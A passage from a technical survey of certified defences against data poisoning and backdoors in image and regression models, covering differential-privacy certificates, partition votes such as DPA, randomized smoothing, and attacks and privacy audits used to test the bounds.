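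When the noise is low, batches with two poisoned records matter a great deal, even if they are rare. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, σ is 0.2, so one poisoned record in a batch can move the sum by five standard deviations and two can move it by ten. The original theorem accounts for a shift of only five standard deviations in both cases.

So the published radii of 127, 89 and 3 currently have no valid proof. The first two may well hold when recalculated with the exact profile, perhaps with small changes, because those experiments used σ = 3. The third, for CIFAR-10, is more doubtful. The new experiments do not settle whether the published radii hold, because they use different models and training lengths. The correction dates from May 2026, and in October Rose and Oprea still described Liu and colleagues' work as an improvement in group-privacy analysis.

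### The cost of estimating the vote

As the previous section showed, the number of trained models caps all these radii, however stable the learner is, because the radii depend on the estimate of p. When all N models agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^{1/N}.

Liu and colleagues' results appear to show such a ceiling. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the maximum radius is 147 for the Rényi vote and 44 for the (ε, δ) vote. The datasets differ in difficulty, but they have the same number of training images and the experiments used 1,000 models for each, so an image on which all the models agree gets the same radius in either dataset.

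Training more models raises the ceiling slowly. For the MNIST setting with μ ≈ 0.044, the Gaussian formula gives these radii for a unanimous vote:

| Models trained | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 73 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 87 |

Training 10,000 models instead of 1,000 takes ten times as much compute and raises the certified radius by 17 poisoned records. If one model out of 1,000 disagrees with the rest, the radius falls only from 56 to 54.

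Training requires considerable computation even for small images. Training one model for 8 epochs on 60,000 images, with 50 altered copies of each, takes 24 million gradient computations, so 1,000 models take 24 billion. The defender also has to keep all the models, because certifying the label of a new input requires running every one of them on it. Liu and colleagues expect this to limit direct use of their method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack. They trained the CIFAR-10 models on subsets of 10,000 images partly to reduce computation.

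The confidence level applies to each test input separately. With a failure probability of 0.001 and 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average because the estimate of p from the votes was too high.

### Federated learning: certified users and certified records

In federated learning, a server sends out the current model, some users update it on their own data, and the server averages their updates. Xie and colleagues certify models trained this way against up to a certain number of malicious users or poisoned records. The two guarantees need different training procedures.

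For user-level privacy, the record is everything one user contributes. The server clips each user's whole update to a fixed length, sums the updates and adds Gaussian noise. Clipping limits the damage whether a malicious user falsifies any amount of data or skips training and sends an arbitrary update. The certificate requires only that the server is honest.

With record-level privacy, which Xie and colleagues call instance-level, each user runs DP-SGD and adds noise locally. When users take several steps before reporting back, the privacy parameter of the shared model is the largest ε among the users, not the sum, because each record belongs to only one user's dataset. This guarantee holds only if every user clips and adds noise as instructed. For example, it covers an honest hospital whose files contain some poisoned scans, but a hospital that tampers with its own training code could break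 it.

For both levels, Xie and colleagues use the average confidence that the trained models give to each class. If F₁ is the average for the winning class and F₂ for the runner-up, the prediction survives any number of malicious users (or poisoned records) below

K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

With F₁ = 0.8, F₂ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, K is 3.4, so the certificate covers three users and all their data at user level, but only three images at record level. If each user holds 600 images, three attackers control 1,800 images. Covering all 600 images of one such user at record level, with the same F₁ and F₂, would require an ε of about 0.0017 and a negligible δ. At δ = 0.001, K stays below 350 however small ε is.

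User-level certificates look much stronger in this comparison, but the same ε is harder to reach at the user level because the noise must hide one user's entire update among those of perhaps a few hundred participants. Record-level noise must hide one image among tens of thousands.

Xie and colleagues tested their certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets. When users' data differed more from one another, the models were less accurate and the certificates tolerated fewer attackers. The number of attackers tolerated also differed between training procedures with the same ε, for example between clipping the update as a whole and clipping it layer by layer. This can happen because K also depends on the gap between F₁ and F₂, which can be wider under one procedure than another at the same ε. Since K comes from applying a single pair (ε, δ) repeatedly, it is also loose in the way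 described at the start of this section, and tracking the full privacy profile could raise it.

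## Is the noise needed, or is bounded influence enough?

DP-SGD caps each record's gradient and then adds noise. The noise lowers accuracy and means the defender must train many models to estimate a vote. If the cap alone were enough, a defender who worries about poisoning but not about privacy could leave out the noise and avoid both problems.

Clipping alone is not enough for a certificate. It limits how far one record can push the weights in a single step, but the learner computes every later gradient at the shifted weights, so a small early push can grow by the end of training. Without noise, the clean and poisoned data give two different models, which may label the same input differently. Some methods avoid noise by tracking upper and lower bounds through every training step, but *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes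 the existing ones as limited to simple training procedures and narrow threat models. A simpler option is to cap each record's influence on the final prediction.

### One record, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, cap that influence with a vote. Their method, DPA for short, has three steps.

1. Assign each training record to one of N parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by N.
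2. Train one ordinary model on each part, without clipping or noise.
3. To classify an input, let all N models vote and output the label with the most votes.

Because the rule assigns each record to a part regardless of the other records, adding or removing one record changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the defender instead cut a numbered list into N equal pieces, inserting one record at the top could shift others across every boundary and change all N models.

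Suppose N = 50, and on one photograph 31 models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 7 vote for other labels. An attacker does the most damage by turning a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which shrinks the margin of 19 by 2. After nine changes the count is at worst 22 to 21 and "cat" still wins, but after ten it could be 21 to 22. The certified radius is therefore 9. In general, R changes cannot overturn a vote margin above 2R. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the old version may be in one part and the new version in another.

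This certificate is exact. Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seeds, so the same data always give the same N models. The defender therefore has no probability to estimate, and the certificate covers the classifier in use. Training also takes little compute, since each image goes into only one model. By their timings, training all 1,200 models in their smaller MNIST ensemble takes about 6.6 hours on one GPU.

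The table shows the results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German set of 39,209 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. The median radius is the number of additions and removals at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
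| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With N parts, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than N/2 changes, so a large radius needs many parts. But more parts leave less data for each model. With 1,200 parts, an MNIST model learns from about 50 digits and is right 77% of the time, which gives the vote a clear majority. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from 50 images. With 1,000 parts of that size, the vote labels only 44.52% of the test images correctly, so it cannot certify half of them at any radius.

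The MNIST figure of 448 is about three and a half times the median of 127 that Liu and colleagues reported for private training, and that median currently lacks a valid proof. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. Still, training more private models could hardly raise the certified radius to 448. Under the Gaussian formula and the previous section's MNIST settings, that radius would require showing that the losing label has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, which nobody could do by sampling.

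Liu and colleagues' own comparison was much less favourable to voting. The best earlier method reached a maximum radius of 125 on MNIST, which is the limit for a vote among 250 models, so the number of models may explain much of the difference.

The amount of data a model needs may limit how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs at least m clean records to predict an input correctly, then no defence trained on n records can tolerate more than roughly n/m poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true and DPA's models are as data-efficient as possible, DPA's radius is within a constant factor of the best possible.

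The radius can be much larger when the defender trusts part of the data. Levine and Feizi also consider an attacker who can only flip labels, so all the models can learn visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 such models is right on 89.02% of test images and has a median radius of 392 flipped labels. The ordinary version's radius of 9 additions and removals covers only four replaced records, because each replacement is one removal and one addition.

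### Overlapping samples and run-off votes

Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on an independent random sample of the data, so one record may land in several samples or in none. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's robustness bounds are probabilistic. As with private training, the defender has to estimate the vote from a finite number of samples.

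Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published CIFAR-10 results for the two approaches. DPA certifies over 46% of test images against 10 poisoned records and about 34% against 20. Bagging and a closely related method certify less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, with a 0.1% chance of error. Part of the gap may come from the bagging papers' somewhat broader threat model.

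Wang and colleagues' own method, finite aggregation, lets samples overlap in a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10 with N = 50, it splits the data into 1,600 pieces and gives each piece to 32 of 1,600 models. Each model still trains on about 1,000 images, and each record still reaches 2% of the models. The gain comes from checking the votes of the specific models that a record reaches.

Suppose 32 models use a piece, and 20 of them vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for something else. An attacker who controls all 32 can take 2 points off the margin for each of the 20, 1 point for each of the 4, and nothing for the 8 that already vote for the runner-up. The total is 44 points, whereas a bound that ignores the votes must assume 64. The certificate adds up the points that the R most damaging pieces can remove and compares the sum with the margin. In DPA the same check would help little,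 because the attacker can pick parts whose single model votes for the winner.

The share of CIFAR-10 test images with a correct label certified against 10 changes rises from 46.44% to 50.31%. On MNIST with N = 1,200, the share certified against 300 changes rises from 77.12% to 80.17%. Accuracy on clean data stays about the same, but the defender trains 32 times as many models.

All these shares come from assessing each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each one. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption for DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a single change. They certified 67.85% of the images individually, but no single change could bring accuracy on the whole test set below 68.79%. The individual certificates therefore slightly understate the guaranteed overall accuracy.

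A plain vote also ignores which of the two leading labels a model prefers if it voted for neither. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. Suppose 50 models split 20 to 14, with the other 16 votes scattered over other labels. If ties go to the winner, the plain vote certifies 3 changes. If those 16 models split 11 to 5 in the second round, the count becomes 31 to 19, and that margin withstands 6 changes.

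The attacker now has other ways to win, so the certificate must account for more than the second margin. Two rivals might both overtake the winner in the first round and eliminate it, or a third label might displace the runner-up and then beat the winner head to head. Rezaei and colleagues compute how many changes each route needs and certify against the one that needs the fewest.

The second round requires no extra training. Adding it to plain DPA raises the certified share by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and 3.14 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 with N = 50 and at least 15 changes, it beats finite aggregation with 1/32 as much training.

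Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over finite aggregation, but the run-off contributes little to them. They come from a version in which each of the 50 voters averages 32 models trained on the same part, and in that version the run-off adds at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10. The effect of averaging also differs oddly between datasets. At 20 changes, doubling the models per part from 16 to 32 raises the certified share from 27.47% to 47.61% on CIFAR-10, but moves it by less than half a point on traffic signs. The smaller gains are safer to rely on because they appear across datasets.

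### The vote as a privacy mechanism

DPA adds no noise, yet its certificate follows from the inequality that defines differential privacy. *Provable Robustness* shows this by imagining a defender who releases one of the N parts at random. If R changes touch at most R parts, at least N − R of the possible releases stay the same, so the probability of any set of outcomes changes by at most R/N. This random release therefore satisfies the privacy inequality for R changes with ε = 0 and δ = R/N.

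Further computation preserves the guarantee, so it also covers the label that a model trained on the chosen part gives to x. The probability of each label is just its share of the vote. If the winner has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the winner keeps at least p₁ − R/N and the runner-up reaches at most p₂ + R/N. The prediction survives if

p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N,

which is the margin rule again: the lead in votes must exceed 2R. The multiclass condition for private learners gives the same answer when one inserts this privacy profile. The theorem counts a substitution as one change, which is correct only if the new record stays in the old record's part. If it can move to another part, the slack is 2R/N.

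The guarantee gives individuals almost no protection. With 50 parts, δ is 0.02 for a change to one record, and a procedure could meet that while publishing a thousand people's records in full from a dataset of 50,000. Abadi and colleagues' rule of thumb would put δ below 0.00002 for a dataset of that size. The real classifier has no randomness, so it lacks even the weak guarantee.

For robustness, however, a δ of 0.02 per record is quite usable. When ε is zero, the slack for R changes grows only in proportion to R, without the exponential factor of ordinary group privacy. In the Gaussian approximation, the 56 changes that the previous section certified for a unanimous private vote on MNIST could move the probability of some outcome by 78 percentage points. In DPA with 1,200 parts, the same number of changes can move a vote share by less than 5 points. The private learner needs near-unanimity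 to keep its prediction under a 78-point shift, and it can reach it because all its models see the full dataset. DPA's models are weaker and disagree more, but DPA can tolerate more disagreement because the changes shift its vote less.

### Clipping and noise varied separately

DP-SGD without enough noise has no useful certificate, but it may still stop real attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying the clipping threshold C and the noise multiplier σ separately. They had reason to expect clipping to help because they had observed that poisoned records tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and in different directions.

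In one set of experiments, an attacker added a single poisoned record with a correct-looking label to the training data so that the retrained model would misclassify one chosen input. For a linear classifier of shopping records, the attack succeeded on 46.58% of targets under ordinary training. Clipping gradients at C = 0.1 without noise reduced this to 9.33%. A looser threshold of C = 4 with σ = 0.01 gave 8.97%. That noise is too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee, because a clipped gradient can be a hundred times as long as the noise's standard deviation in any one coordinate. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, clipping alone reduced the success rate to 1.33%.

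Clipping was much less useful once the attacker could add several poisoned records, because clipped gradients that point the same way still add up. The attack's success rate against the linear classifier stayed above 94% at every threshold Hong and colleagues tried, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.14% and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5. But the model also lost about 75% of its accuracy, so this was hardly a usable defence.

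Other attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, with 40 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The table gives the model's loss of accuracy as a percentage of its clean accuracy.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Clipping only |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 2.8% | 1.1% (C = 4) |
| Optimised poison | 17.8% | 21.7% (C = 2) |

Adding noise to the best clipping threshold worsened the result for random flips and made little difference for the optimised attack. The optimised poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Hong and colleagues call it unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would catch it. But it shows that a cap on each record is a weak defence when nothing limits the number of records, because every copy can stay within the cap while their sum dominates training.

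These experiments support clipping as a lightweight defence against one or a few poisoned records. But they used small models and existing attacks, and an attacker who designs poison to get around clipping might do better.

### Making a robust estimator private

Many estimators in classical statistics, such as the median, resist corruption without any randomness. If 101 records have the values 1 to 101, the median is 51, and an attacker has to replace ten of the smaller values with larger ones to move it to 61. The median is not differentially private, but one can make it private by adding randomness that reflects how many records would have to change to produce each output.

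Asi and colleagues use this idea for robust estimators in general. Let len(D, t) be the smallest number of records in D that someone would have to replace to make the estimator output t. The private version outputs t with

Pr[t] ∝ e^{−ε·len(D, t)/2}.

Replacing one record changes len by at most 1 for every t, so each weight and the total that normalises the weights change by a factor of at most e^{ε/2}. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives differential privacy with δ = 0. In the example, with ε = 1 and outputs restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 101, the private median is within 10 of the true one about 99.5% of the time.

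For the result to be accurate, outputs far from the truth must be both hard to reach and not too numerous. Suppose the estimator keeps its error below α when an attacker corrupts a fraction τ of the n records. Any output with a larger error then takes more than τn replacements, so its weight is below e^{−ετn/2}. But if the output is a list of d numbers within a range of size R, the number of distinct bad outputs grows roughly like R^d. The small weights outweigh that number only if ετn exceeds d·log R by a constant factor. Asi and colleagues' theorem accordingly requires

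τ ≳ (d·log R + log(1/β))/(nε),

where β is the allowed failure probability and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors in 1/α. The private estimator then has the same error as the robust one, up to a constant.

If we ignore those hidden factors and set n = 10,000, ε = 1, R = 1,000 and β = 0.001, a single number requires robustness to about 0.14% corruption, a list of 100 numbers to about 7%, and a list of 1,000 to about 69%. The last requirement is impossible to meet, because no estimator can be reliable when most of its data are corrupt. This dependence on d weakens the equivalence between privacy and robustness. For a single number, the best private and robust errors match up to a constant, as described earlier, but in d dimensions Asi and colleagues' general result leaves a gap of about a factor of d. Their construction still gives nearly optimal private estimators for several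 particular problems, including linear regression with Gaussian data.

With δ = 0, the defender also needs a known limit on where the answer can lie. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues found the same construction independently. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), they show that a positive δ removes this requirement if the robust estimator satisfies a stronger, worst-case form of robustness. They also caution that a general conversion like this does not always turn the best robust estimator into the best private one.

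Running time is a further obstacle, since computing len may mean searching over every possible corrupted dataset. Hopkins and colleagues get around this for some problems with robust estimators based on sums of squares, a technique that replaces the search with a tractable optimisation problem. To estimate the mean of d-dimensional data with known spread to within α, their algorithm needs about

(d + log(1/β))/α² + (d + log(1/β))/(αε) + (d·log R)/ε

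records, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, and with β moderate, the three terms are roughly 10,000, 1,000 and 700. Most of the data would be necessary without privacy. The same algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted records, at the cost of an error roughly proportional to that fraction. It also meets Georgiev and Hopkins's condition for private algorithms to be robust on that scale, because log(1/β) is added to d instead of multiplying it.

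These theorems are about estimating parameters from well-behaved data, and nobody can compute len for a deep network. The partition vote is easier to handle because one changed record moves each label's count by at most 1. A defender can make a single prediction private by choosing each label with probability proportional to e^{ε·votes/2}. With ε = 1, the photograph with 31 votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog" gets a label other than "cat" less than once in 10,000 draws. Each further input uses up more of the privacy budget, whereas the plain vote can certify any number of inputs without randomness.

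## What if records are only slightly perturbed, or the test input is changed too?

Certificates based on record-level privacy or partition votes count how many records changed and ignore how much each one changed. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel by one grey level in each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Nobody would notice, and the change would probably have little effect on training. But under record-level privacy, it counts as 60,000 replaced records, and the private training runs described earlier could certify at most 56 additions and removals. A partition vote does no better, because the attack alters every part.

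Record-level certificates also don't protect against a trigger in the test input. Defenders can address both problems by adding noise to the data itself.

### Measuring neighbours by distance

The definition of differential privacy works with any choice of neighbouring datasets. Instead of counting how many records differ, a defender can write all the training features as one list of numbers and call two datasets neighbours if the Euclidean distance between their lists is small. The defender makes training private in this sense by adding Gaussian noise to every feature of every record and training on the noisy copy. This works with any learning algorithm, without clipping, because further computation on the noisy copy cannot weaken the guarantee.

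Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each feature, and suppose the attacker moves k records by a distance of at most r each. Squared distances add up across records, so the whole dataset moves by at most

√(r² + r² + … + r²) = r√k.

Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the direction from the clean dataset to the corrupted one matters. The problem is then the same as the earlier one of a single number published with Gaussian noise, with a shift of r√k/σ standard deviations. If p is the probability of the winning label, a two-class smoothed prediction survives if

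r√k/σ < Φ⁻¹(p), or equivalently k < (σ · Φ⁻¹(p)/r)².

For r = 0.1, σ = 1 and p = 0.99, this allows 541 perturbed records. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel of an MNIST image by one grey level moves the image a distance of slightly more than 0.1.

The square root appears because each record has its own noise and the shifts to different records are at right angles to each other. In DP-SGD, all the corrupted gradients can push the same sum in the same direction, so k records can shift it k times as far as one. The attack on all 60,000 images moves the dataset by only 0.96, so at σ = 1 it cannot change any smoothed prediction with p above 0.84.

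The number of certified records falls quickly as the change to each record grows. At r = 1, the same vote certifies only 5 records. A 3-by-3 white patch on a black background is a change of r = 3, and the certificate does not cover even one such image. The noise is also severe, since σ = 1 equals the full range from black to white.

### From noisy labels to noisy images

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced smoothing over the training data, and applied it to labels. Their defender flips each binary training label with probability γ, trains a classifier, and takes the most likely prediction over the random flips. They prove that an attacker who flips k labels cannot change the prediction if

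k ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2γ) · ln((1 − γ)/γ)).

At p = 0.99, this certifies no flips for γ = 0.1 and four for γ = 0.3. But more label noise usually lowers p, so a larger γ is not always better. The formula is also loose, since a combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

To certify more than a few flips, the defender has to show that p is extremely close to 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues do this without training many models. They fit a linear classifier by least squares on fixed image features, so its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, with weights that depend only on the features. The classifier outputs label 1 when the score is at least one half. The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on the probability that random label flips push the score across this threshold. A computer can evaluate the bound directly,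 without sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

They tested the method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Without a defence, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips each. With γ = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier is correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. By the formula, each of these certificates requires the losing label's probability to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by training models and counting votes.

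On CIFAR-10, half of the test images are classified correctly with a certificate against 175 label flips. Levine and Feizi's partition vote, in the version designed for attackers who change only labels, reached 392 flips on the same measure. It also used features learned without labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method can also be viewed as a defence against clean-label attacks, since altering an image until it no longer fits its label has much the same effect as changing the label. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the features stay fixed, and an altered training image changes the weights αᵢ.

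In *RAB* (2020), Weber, Xu and colleagues smooth over the images instead. They train one classifier on each of many noisy copies of the training set and take a vote. Their certificate holds up to a limit on the total distance that the dataset moves, so it follows the Gaussian formula above. To cover k records at the same r, σ must grow in proportion to √k. If an attacker moves 300 images by a distance of 1 each, even a vote with p = 0.99 requires σ above 7, and no classifier could learn from images that noisy.

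### Combining noise with subsampling

Rose and Oprea reduce the noise required by training each model on a small random sample of the records, as in bagging, so that each model's data excludes most of the corrupted records. They produce each model in the vote as follows.

1. Draw a bag of b training records at random, with replacement.
2. Add noise to the features of each record in the bag and, if the attacker may change labels, randomly change some labels.
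3. Train a model on the result.
4. Add noise to the test input if the attacker may change it, and record the model's label for it.

Rose and Oprea's attack budget has the four limits from the first section, including the number of changed records (k), the distance each may move (r) and the distance the test input may move (t). The attacker can replace records but not insert or delete them. With no limit on r, the budget is the usual count of arbitrarily bad records. Rose and Oprea compute a region, the set of all budgets for which they can prove that a prediction stays the same, whereas most earlier papers report a single radius.

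They find the region by using f-divergences to bound how far an attack can move the distribution of the noisy data. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of f(P/Q) under Q. The hockey-stick divergences are one family of f-divergences, and they carry the same information as the privacy profile. Given upper limits on the divergences, solving a small optimisation problem gives the worst vote shares the attacker could produce for the winner, the runner-up and all other labels. The prediction is certified if the winner still leads with those shares.

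The remaining task is to calculate the limits. A bag that contains s corrupted records moves by at most r√s, and s follows a binomial distribution with b draws and probability k/n, where n is the size of the training set. Divergences are convex, so the divergence for the whole procedure is at most the average over bags:

D_f ≤ Σₛ Pr[s corrupted records in the bag] · D_f(Gaussians r√s/σ standard deviations apart).

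If the attacker also moves the test input, √(r²s + t²) replaces r√s.

If 300 MNIST training images (0.5% of the training set) are corrupted and each bag holds 100 images, about 61% of bags contain no corrupted image, 30% contain one and 9% contain more. Without feature noise, the defender must assume that every bag with a corrupted image votes for whatever label the attacker wants. The attacker may control 39% of the votes, so the winning label needs a lead of 79 percentage points. The table shows how feature noise with σ = 0.5 changes this, using total variation, the f-divergence that gives the largest change in any event's probability.

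| Distance r per image | Largest change in a vote share | Lead the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points | 57 points |
| 2 | 38 points | 76 points |
| no limit | 39 points | 79 points |

Rose and Oprea observe the same pattern in their experiments with these bags and this noise. At r = 1, the vote withstands a substantially larger share of corrupted images than with no limit on r, but by r = 2 the benefit has almost disappeared. Feature noise also always makes the vote less accurate than plain bagging on clean data. They recommend plain bagging when the attacker may make large changes.

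The advantage over *RAB* is much larger. In a backdoor experiment on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, the attacker could move each corrupted training image and the test image by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training set corrupted, about 260 images, the combined method certified a correct label for over 45% of test images. *RAB* certified none once corruption exceeded 0.5%. This is because, under the Gaussian formula with σ = 1, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models trained on fully noised data could certify a prediction against fewer than ten such corrupted images.

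Label noise helped only on two-class problems. On the digits 1 and 7, heavy feature and label noise extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set, further than plain bagging. On all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, label noise did not improve on bagging. Rose and Oprea point out that a noisy image still contains a lot of information, but its label is the only indication of the correct answer.

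The shape of the noise matters less. Rose and Oprea found uniform and Laplace noise competitive with Gaussian noise only when the attacker was limited by the sum of absolute pixel changes rather than by Euclidean distance.

These experiments used 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. The bags are small, so each model takes little compute to train. The 99.9% confidence level covers all the test images at once, which is stricter than a separate 99.9% for each image. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise, so better settings may exist.

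### Private training with a noisy test input

A defender who already trains with DP-SGD can extend the certificate to backdoors by adding Gaussian noise to the test input. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues treat the trained model and the noisy input as two outputs of one private procedure. The two noise sources are independent, so their privacy losses add, and the numerical method used for the steps of DP-SGD also gives a privacy profile for the pair. The certificate covers an attacker who adds or removes up to R training records and moves the test input by up to t.

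If DP-SGD behaves approximately like a single Gaussian, with a shift of μ standard deviations per record, the two-class condition becomes

√((Rμ)² + (t/σ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is now the noise on the test input. For the MNIST runs with μ ≈ 0.044 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, this certifies 56 changes to the training set if the test input stays the same. With σ = 0.2, the number falls to about 51 for t = 0.2 and about 33 for t = 0.4. At t = 0.5, the certificate fails even without poisoning. A trigger with t = 0.5 could be a single pixel whose brightness changes by half the range, so the guarantee covers only very faint triggers. More test noise would cover larger ones, if the models could still agree on the label.

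Saxena and colleagues also combine test noise with the partition vote. The vote contributes its slack of R/N from the previous section, and in the remaining cases only the change to the test input matters. If δ_test is the privacy profile of the test noise, the profile of the combination is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε).

With 100 parts, two classes and p = 0.95, the prediction withstands a test perturbation of up to 1.64σ if the training data are clean, 1.45σ after 10 changes to the training data, and 0.42σ after 40. The defender trains the 100 models once and can reuse them for every test input, running them on many noisy copies of each.

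Saxena and colleagues measured how the share of test images with a correct, certified label depends on R for several sizes of test perturbation. On MNIST, they compared 8 epochs of DP-SGD with votes over 100 and 130 parts. On CIFAR-10, they compared 10 epochs of DP-SGD with a vote over 100 parts. They trained the partition models on images with the same Gaussian noise as the test images, so that the models would learn to classify noisy inputs.

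Another MNIST experiment covers an attacker who perturbs training images slightly and moves the test image by up to 0.2. Here the defender adds noise to the training images and then trains with DP-SGD. The noise often makes a clean image and its perturbed version indistinguishable, and DP-SGD has to hide the difference only in the remaining cases. Saxena and colleagues prove that the privacy profile shrinks by a factor

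w = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

where σ is the noise on the training images. For r = σ/2, w is about 0.20.

The theorem does not specify whether r is the distance for each image or for all the changed images together. The proof compares all the changed images at once, so it is valid only for the total distance, which is r√k when k images each move by r. Using the total distance, w is 0.92 for 50 images that each move by σ/2, so the noise on the training images adds almost nothing to the certificate. If the experiment used the distance for each image, its certificates for many perturbed images are too large. A proof that compares the images one at a time could probably recover much of the noise's benefit, because on average only about 10 of the 50 images would remain distinguishable.

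## How close do real attacks come to the guarantee?

For a given learner and input, no valid proof can certify a prediction against as many poisoned records as a working attack uses, so attacks limit how much the certificates could improve. If the best known attack needs far more records than the certified radius, the proof is loose, nobody has found the best attack, or both.

### Attacks on private regression

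Ma and colleagues proved a limit on how far k changes can lower the attacker's expected cost, and built attacks to compare with that limit. They attacked two simple kinds of private learner. One adds a random term to the objective that training minimises, and the other trains normally and then adds noise to the finished weights. The attacker picks k records and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the cost, averaged over the learner's noise. After each step, the attacker moves the records back into the permitted range of values so that they are not obvious outliers.

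One experiment trains private logistic regression with ε = 0.1 on 317 points in the plane, where a diagonal line separates the two classes. The attacker has a separate test set in which a vertical line separates the classes. The table gives the expected cost for three goals, and the attacker wants a low cost.

| Attacker's goal | 10 points poisoned | All 317 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that disagree with the vertical line | −0.60 | −1.79 |
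| Predictions that agree with the vertical line | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| One particular model | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Poisoning ten points was not enough to lower the cost significantly. At ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that ten changes can reduce a positive cost by a factor of at most 2.7, so it does limit the attacker here. For 317 changes, the limit is a factor of e^{31.7}, or about 60 trillion, but in the last row, poisoning all the points instead of ten reduces the cost by a factor of only about three.

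The learner's own noise partly explains why real attacks do less damage than the theorem allows. If the attacker replaced the training data with the test set, training without noise would produce the target model exactly. With noise, the expected cost after that replacement is 2.12, and even the optimised poison leaves a cost of 1.1 to 1.2. The theorem does not account for this effect because it uses only the privacy inequality.

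Ma and colleagues also attacked learners trained on real data. One was private ridge regression with ε = 1, trained on 1,598 red wines with quality scores. The attacker wanted one of the worst wines to get the highest score, and poisoning 100 records, about 6% of the data, lowered the attacker's cost substantially. The theorem's lower limit on that cost after 100 changes is e^{−100} times the cost without poisoning, which is practically zero. In a medical dataset of 310 patients, with ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the model towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal spines as normal.

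Ma and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap between their attacks and the theorem. The theorem covers every private learner, so an analysis of a particular learner might prove a stronger limit. Or their attacks may be too weak, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best poison. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Using poison to measure privacy

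The theorem implies that if a few poisoned records have a large effect, ε cannot be small. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this to measure the privacy of DP-SGD. Such a measurement is called a privacy audit.

1. Replace k records in a dataset with poison.
2. Train several hundred models on the clean data and several hundred on the poisoned data.
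3. Apply the same yes-or-no test to every model, such as whether its error on the poisoned example is below a threshold.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound p₁ on the probability of "yes" after poisoning, and an upper bound p₀ on that probability for clean data.

With δ = 0, group privacy requires p₁ ≤ e^{kε}p₀, so

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p₁/p₀).

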